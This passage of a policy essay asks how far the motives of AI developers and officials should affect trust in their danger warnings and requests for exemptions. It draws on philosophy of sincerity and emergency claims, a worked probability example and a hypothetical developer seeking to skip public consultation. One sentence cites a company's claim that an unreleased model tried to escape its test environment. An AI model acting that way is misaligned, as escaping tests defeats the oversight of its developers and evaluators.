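| Does the remedy fit the threat? | Poorly, especially the government-wide ban | Liability covers some harms; "hoax" offers no remedy | Varies from incident reports to air strikes on data centres |
| Does it bind the speaker? | No | No | Seldom, since they have no models |
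| Can outsiders check the evidence? | Two courts examined the Pentagon's reasons and disagreed | Hard to check, because much of the claim is about motives | Published research, yes; private forecasts, less so |
| Does the exemption expire? | The Pentagon's designation has no end date; the Fable 5 shutdown lasted under three weeks | The moratorium on state laws would have lasted ten years | The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause; a 2025 call to ban superintelligence had no date |
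| Is the message consistent? | No: "hostile" in a memo, "very close" in an email | No: a "hoax", but one model needed export controls | Mostly, in public |
| Does conduct change with circumstances? | Officials worked with Anthropic on Mythos while defending the ban | Sacks urged a slowdown in September 2026 | Some forecasters have revised their dates publicly |
| Were past predictions kept? | The Pentagon reported no sabotage in the August case | Mixed | Mixed |

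Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. He had no AI company to protect, but he asked for a far more drastic exemption than any developer has requested.

### Does a smaller stake make a claim more credible?

A warning is somewhat more credible when the speaker has less money at stake, because they have less financial reason to exaggerate. If a professor and a chief executive describe the same danger, the professor's statement is better evidence that someone without shares in the company would believe it. But the professor gives up nothing by asking for a long pause, so a developer's support for a pause that would cost it billions of dollars can be better evidence than the professor's.

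Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is an example. Its finance chief estimated that the government's measures could cost the company between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic might have hoped to win customers who admired its stand, and government lawyers pointed out that its revenue grew in the following months. Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the terms.

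The Pentagon case also shows that people can distort a claim without a financial motive. Nothing in Lin's rulings suggests that Hegseth or Michael stood to profit from the designation. They seem to have cared about who was in charge, and Hegseth mentioned "Silicon Valley ideology" and being held hostage by "Big Tech" in his announcement. Someone who sees a contract dispute as a challenge to his authority can easily come to see the other side as a saboteur.

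Researchers also have reputations to defend, an interest they would not have to disclose on a conflict-of-interest form. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Marcus still thinks the method has deep limits, and he may be right about some of them, but someone known for that prediction has a reason to treat every disappointing model as confirmation. People who have warned of extinction for twenty years have a similar reason to see impressive models as signs of a coming catastrophe.

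People can disclose a financial interest, sell it or put it in a trust. Ideology and status are harder to remove, so it helps to look for people who disagree with their own side. Henderson's dissent is stronger evidence against the designation than a similar opinion from a Biden appointee would have been. EFF has opposed export controls on software for three decades, so its view of the Fable 5 controls is weaker evidence, but its admission that AI hacking may justify some regulation is stronger evidence for the same reason.

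## Does the motive matter if the danger is real?

Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to punish Anthropic did not settle whether the military could safely rely on Claude. People with bad motives sometimes give true warnings, so a critic who proves that a warning is a pretext still has to ask whether the danger exists. If anyone can check the evidence, the speaker's motive hardly matters to that question. The motive matters more when the public has to take the speaker's word, or when the speaker wants the state to use its power over other people.

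### Why a self-interested warning can be true

Someone who judges a claim solely by its origin commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains that a claim's history may be informative but need not determine whether it is true. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of someone who attacks smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The attack fails because overwhelming evidence, unrelated to the Nazis, shows that smoking is harmful.

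If a chief executive warns that an AI model can break into hospital computers, the executive's shares in the company don't affect whether the model can do so. Rejecting every warning that benefits the speaker would mean ignoring warnings from most of the people who work with the most capable models.

According to Schofield (2008), in *How Politicians Mislead Us*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wondered how opponents managed to defeat good measures with bad arguments. One such argument was to accuse the proposer of bad motives. Bentham listed it among the "fallacies of danger", arguments used to suppress discussion by raising alarm.

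### When the public has to take someone's word

The defence of self-interested warnings works for arguments but not for testimony. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that a liar can make a valid argument, which anyone can check, but that a liar's testimony deserves little credit. Readers can judge Amodei's argument for a waiting period between models without knowing anything about him. But a company's statement that an unreleased model tried to escape its test environment is testimony, so its credibility depends on the company's honesty.

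People also rely on sources they cannot check when those sources have a good record. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who cannot search millions of positions trusts its suggested move because of how the program works. Asking what produced a belief is reasonable when nobody can examine it directly.

Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes how people's belief in a claim can be evidence for it, if the best explanation for why they believe it is that it is true. Offering a better explanation weakens that evidence. When a company warns that its model is dangerous, a critic can answer that the company would have issued the warning even if the model were safe, because alarm helps it win a favourable law.

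An invented example shows how much this answer should count. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A company with nothing to gain would warn the public 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe. A company that profits from alarm would also warn 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, but 60 per cent of the time if it were safe. An outside laboratory then runs a test that detects 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones.

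| What the listener has learned | Chance of danger if the company has nothing to gain | Chance of danger if the company profits from alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The company warns of danger | 69% | 27% |
| The outside test also finds danger | Over 99% | 97% |

Outsiders need to know less about the speaker when they can check more of the evidence. The company's motive makes a difference of 42 percentage points after the warning alone, but only about 2 after the test.

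Even the self-interested warning raises the estimate, from 20 to 27 per cent. It would leave the estimate unchanged only if the company were as likely to warn about a safe model as about a dangerous one. A listener who concluded from the company's profits that the model was probably safe would commit the genetic fallacy. Spector (2019), in *Constructing Crisis*, similarly treats every claim of crisis as an assertion of somebody's interests, but distinguishes doubting a claim from dismissing it.

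The outside test has this effect only if the company did not choose it. A company that runs twenty tests and publishes the most frightening result has released real evidence, but its motive has influenced what the public sees.

### What a false reason takes from the public

Even if the evidence is public and everyone agrees that the danger is real, a government or company might cite the danger while acting for another reason. The remaining question is whether this wrongs anybody.

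Immanuel Kant proposed a relevant test in 1795. He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. For example, a large state that plans to take over its small neighbours cannot announce the plan, because they would unite against it.

An AI developer might follow the principle of asking to skip public consultation when attackers would strike before it ended, or of citing danger whenever a consultation might go against it. Both principles might lead to the same request on a particular day, but the developer could announce only the first. If it announced the second, nobody would believe its next warning.

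The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains several limits of this test. The test applies to the principle behind an action, not the person's motives, so a greedy developer could pass by following a respectable principle. Passing also does not prove that an action is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and still carry it out. Some good plans fail the test. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, although they can defend the general principle that raids may be secret. Kant did not say how general the principle should be, and a vague enough principle will almost always pass.

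Micah Schwartzman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, argues in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that judges must believe the reasons they give, which is a stricter demand than having a principle that could be made public. In his view, people deserve reasons they can understand and, at least in principle, accept, because the state can force them to obey. Judges make mistakes, so they have to publish their reasons for others to test. But if the published reason is not the judge's own, critics test the wrong one and the actual basis of the decision goes unexamined.

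Schwartzman's *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) makes a broader case. Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), defends a similar duty for citizens and public officials when they justify political decisions, and rejects the idea that private sincerity is enough. An official who tells colleagues the real reason but tells the public a different one has still kept the public out of the discussion.

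*Korematsu* shows that when officials hide their real reason for a policy, people lose the chance to challenge it. General DeWitt believed that no amount of time would reveal which Japanese Americans were loyal, but the War Department removed that reason from his report. Justice Murphy argued that there had been time for hearings, and he could have won that argument without addressing DeWitt's real reason.

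Hiding the real motive does harm even if the policy works. Suppose a government cites biological weapons to justify licensing powerful AI models, but mainly wants power over companies that criticise it. The licences might make an attack less likely. But legislators would spend their time on pathogens and might never discuss how to stop officials from withdrawing a critic's licence. If they had known the real reason, they could have added a right of appeal.

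A measure is also harder to end when officials give a false reason for it. If they say a licence exists to prevent biological attacks but want it to control critics, they will look for another justification to keep it when better defences arrive and citizens expect it to end.

Schwartzman wrote about people who exercise or discuss public power, and a private company does not normally owe the public an explanation for what it sells. But his argument applies to a developer that asks the state for a rule or an exemption, because legislators who accept a false reason will pass it on to everyone the law affects.

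### Does sincerity ask too much?

Most people act from several motives, so nearly everyone would violate a duty to have only good ones. Schwartzman's principle requires only that judges believe the published reason is enough to justify the decision. They may have other reasons and keep them private. Schwartzman's 2011 article also rejects a strict requirement about what motivates the speaker.

A chief executive who wants profit can therefore be sincere in Schwartzman's sense, as long as he believes the danger alone would justify the law. Schwartzman's standard is more lenient than the strict definition of pretext, which covers an executive who believes in the danger but acts only for profit.

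Neblo's *Motive Matters* describes a case in which overlooking a bad motive is uncomfortable. A man opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes Black people, although reasonable people also oppose it with respectable arguments. Neblo distinguishes people who disagree because of good reasons from those who could cite good reasons but aren't moved by them. The man's dislike is a good reason to distrust his judgement, but it does not refute the respectable arguments. A legislator can treat a greedy AI developer the same way, by answering its arguments and checking its testimony.

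The problem is harder with a group, which may have no single motive. A company may ask for an exemption because its chief scientist fears an attack, its sales director wants to beat a competitor and its lawyer wants to avoid a lawsuit. Schwartzman considers a similar problem in courts with several judges. If two judges think two good reasons support a decision but a third accepts only one of them, the third should not sign an opinion that asserts both. All three can still agree, without lying, to publish only the reason they share.

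A company could follow that practice by publishing only reasons that the people responsible for the request consider sufficient. But most staff never take part in these decisions, and the executive who signs the letter may know little about why colleagues supported it. Sincerity is therefore more useful in large organisations as a rule for the people who write and approve statements than as a description of what the organisation believes.

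The philosopher Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, goes further and argues that whether a decision is justified depends on how good the reasoning is, not on the judge's sincerity. Schwartzman agrees that an insincere judge can give a sound reason and a sincere judge a bad one, but replies that judges are more likely to find sound reasons among those they believe, and that insincere reasons prevent useful criticism.

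Golding has the better case when people have plenty of time and evidence. They can study a proposed AI law clause by clause and adopt it if it works, whatever its sponsor thinks. But someone who claims urgency usually asks them to give up some of that time or evidence, so they rely more on that person's belief that the stated reason is good enough.

Some writers defend insincere arguments. *The Case for Insincerity* (2003) asks whether religious citizens may offer secular reasons for a law without accepting them. A believer might do so out of respect for people who do not share the faith.

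The political theorist Jon Elster gives another reason for tolerance, which he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Selfish speakers need to give an audience public-spirited reasons, and they look opportunistic if they later abandon those reasons. A developer that endorses independent testing for the publicity may find it awkward to oppose a law that requires testing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union, speaking in public seemed to make lobbyists appeal to their own interests more often than they did in private.

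### A sincere claim can still ask for too much

The danger and the motive can vary independently, as four hypothetical developers show. Each asks to keep all its safety tests secret permanently.

| | The developer is sincere | The developer is using a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | It fears that attackers could use details from its tests | It cites those attackers to hide an embarrassing result |
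| The danger is not real | It has misread a faulty test and fears attackers who could do nothing with the details | It knows the details are harmless and invents the threat |

Both developers in the top row face a real danger, so they should be able to withhold only the details that would help attackers. Neither developer in the bottom row should be allowed secrecy because of a danger that isn't real. The motive affects how far to trust a developer next time and whether to punish it, but not how much secrecy the danger requires.

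A developer can tell the truth about the threat and about its motives and still ask for too much secrecy. Most safety results would not help anyone carry out an attack, and few of the dangerous details will stay dangerous forever. People may overlook this because they like the developer and have confirmed that the threat exists.

Mittiga, a political theorist who writes about the climate emergency, argues that no environmental policy, "however effective or direly needed", could legitimize a regime that committed horrifying violations of human rights. AI developers ask for much less than permission to violate human rights, but a real danger can still justify one measure they propose without justifying everything they want.

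In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, Jennifer Rubenstein (2015) recommends studying emergency claims instead of emergencies themselves. Particular people make these claims to a particular audience, which can accept, ignore or reject them, and background conditions affect how they sound. Rubenstein allows claimants to appeal to fear or pity, so an alarming tone is not a sign of bad faith, but says that democratically legitimate claims do not depend on coercion or manipulation.

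Rubenstein identifies three troubling features of these claims, and each suggests something to check about a request:

- Emergency claims can serve both weak and powerful people. When an engineer warns the public about an employer's unsafe model, the claim may give outsiders some control. When the employer uses the same warning to justify deciding alone, it gains power that it did not need to describe the danger.
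- They often disadvantage people whose problems are chronic. A hiring program that has unfairly rejected applicants for years may look less urgent than a model that became dangerous last week. A legislature should ask which existing problems would lose time, money or legal protection.
- They often reinforce existing hierarchies. A large developer already has more lawyers, money and access to officials than the people its models affect. If an exemption also removes their chance to comment, the gap gets wider.

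Rubenstein cites the argument over gun violence in Chicago in 2014. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the situation an "emergency state" and complained that the city had no plan for reconstruction. The journalist Roland Martin wanted the government to send the National Guard. Both men seem to have sincerely wanted fewer shootings. But rebuilding a neighbourhood and sending soldiers into it give power to very different people, so agreeing that there was an emergency left most of the argument unresolved.

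### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

The seven tests can help a legislator guess whether a speaker is sincere, but the guess may be wrong. Some conditions limit the damage either way. The example of a hypothetical developer called Calder shows how these conditions would work.

Calder has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The law requires 60 days of public consultation before anyone outside the company can use such a model. Calder says that attackers will have a similar model in 40 days, and that hospitals and power companies need its model now to repair their systems. It asks to skip consultation on this model and all its future ones. A competitor also plans to launch a similar product in 40 days, so an early start would win Calder many customers. Nobody outside the company knows whether its executives worry more about the attackers or the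 competitor.

The claimant carries the burden of proof, so Calder has to show that attackers are close, that its model would repair flaws faster than existing tools, and that a shorter consultation would not be enough. If it cannot, the consultation goes ahead. Calder can show sensitive evidence to a reviewer under seal.

The required level of proof should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose skipping consultation does some harm, because the public loses the chance to spot problems, and waiting would do ten times as much harm if Calder is right. Skipping is then worthwhile if the chance that Calder is right exceeds one in ten, so Calder does not need to prove its case beyond doubt.

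But if Calder could also choose its own figure for the size of the disaster, it could say that waiting would be a thousand times worse, and then a chance of just over one in a thousand would be enough. So it needs evidence for both the size of the harm and its likelihood.

If the danger is real and moving fast, Calder might lose three days preparing its case. Worse, Calder may be right but have little evidence because nobody has seen this kind of attack before, in which case the rule would reject a true warning.

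**The exemption covers only what is needed to address the threat.** Calder may give this model to hospitals and power companies to repair flaws. General sales must wait for the consultation, which starts immediately, and future models need new applications. This gives Calder most of what it wanted if it was afraid for the hospitals, but little if it mainly wanted to beat its competitor.

This safeguard doesn't protect anyone the regulator leaves off the list. If the list covered only hospitals and power companies, attackers could hit a water company on day 20. Officials could add the water company in advance if they thought of it, but every addition takes time, and a fast threat may spread to new targets before officials can list them.

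Calder's exemption expires on day 60, when the consultation closes. To extend it, Calder has to present new evidence. The exemption lapses if nobody renews it, so it can't become permanent just because officials are busy.

If attacks are still increasing on day 60, a hospital could lose access to the model halfway through its repairs. Calder's security staff would also have to spend part of the emergency writing a renewal application. Allowing two extra weeks while an official considers the application would reduce the risk of hospitals losing access, but Calder would get the extra time even if its case was poor.

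**Someone who does not gain from the decision should make it.** Neither Calder nor its competitor, which would gain from a refusal, should decide. A minister who has promised to make the country a leader in AI is also a poor choice. The application goes to a judge, who takes advice from security experts with no financial stake in either company and must answer within two days. Leonov (2017), in a dissertation on emergency powers, concludes that judicial review of the executive helps to make emergency government legitimate. Review does not guarantee legitimacy, since the Supreme Court reviewed the exclusion of Japanese Americans and allowed it.

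Two days could matter in a fast attack. The experts would also know the model less well than Calder's engineers do, and might refuse a request that the engineers know is necessary. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Each extra person who reads the evidence could leak it.

Within 90 days of the expiry date, an auditor who can demand Calder's records publishes a report comparing what the company told the judge with what its staff knew at the time. The auditor also considers whether the consultation turned up problems that Calder should have mentioned. If Calder hid evidence against its case, it pays back what it earned from the early release and cannot use the fast procedure for two years.

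The penalty should not depend on whether the attack happened, since Calder's repairs may have prevented it. Even with that rule, a cautious lawyer might advise an honest company to keep quiet about an uncertain danger. A later review cannot undo a catastrophe, so the harder the harm would be to reverse, the more the public has to rely on checks that come before the decision.

Preparing the evidence and getting a ruling would take Calder five days instead of 60, leaving 35 days before it expects the attackers. If the attackers were only three days away, five days would be too long. To cover that case, the law could let Calder supply hospitals for 72 hours before the judge rules, once a year and whenever it chose, if it applied to the judge the same day. A dishonest company would get three days it did not deserve, but that is probably worth allowing.
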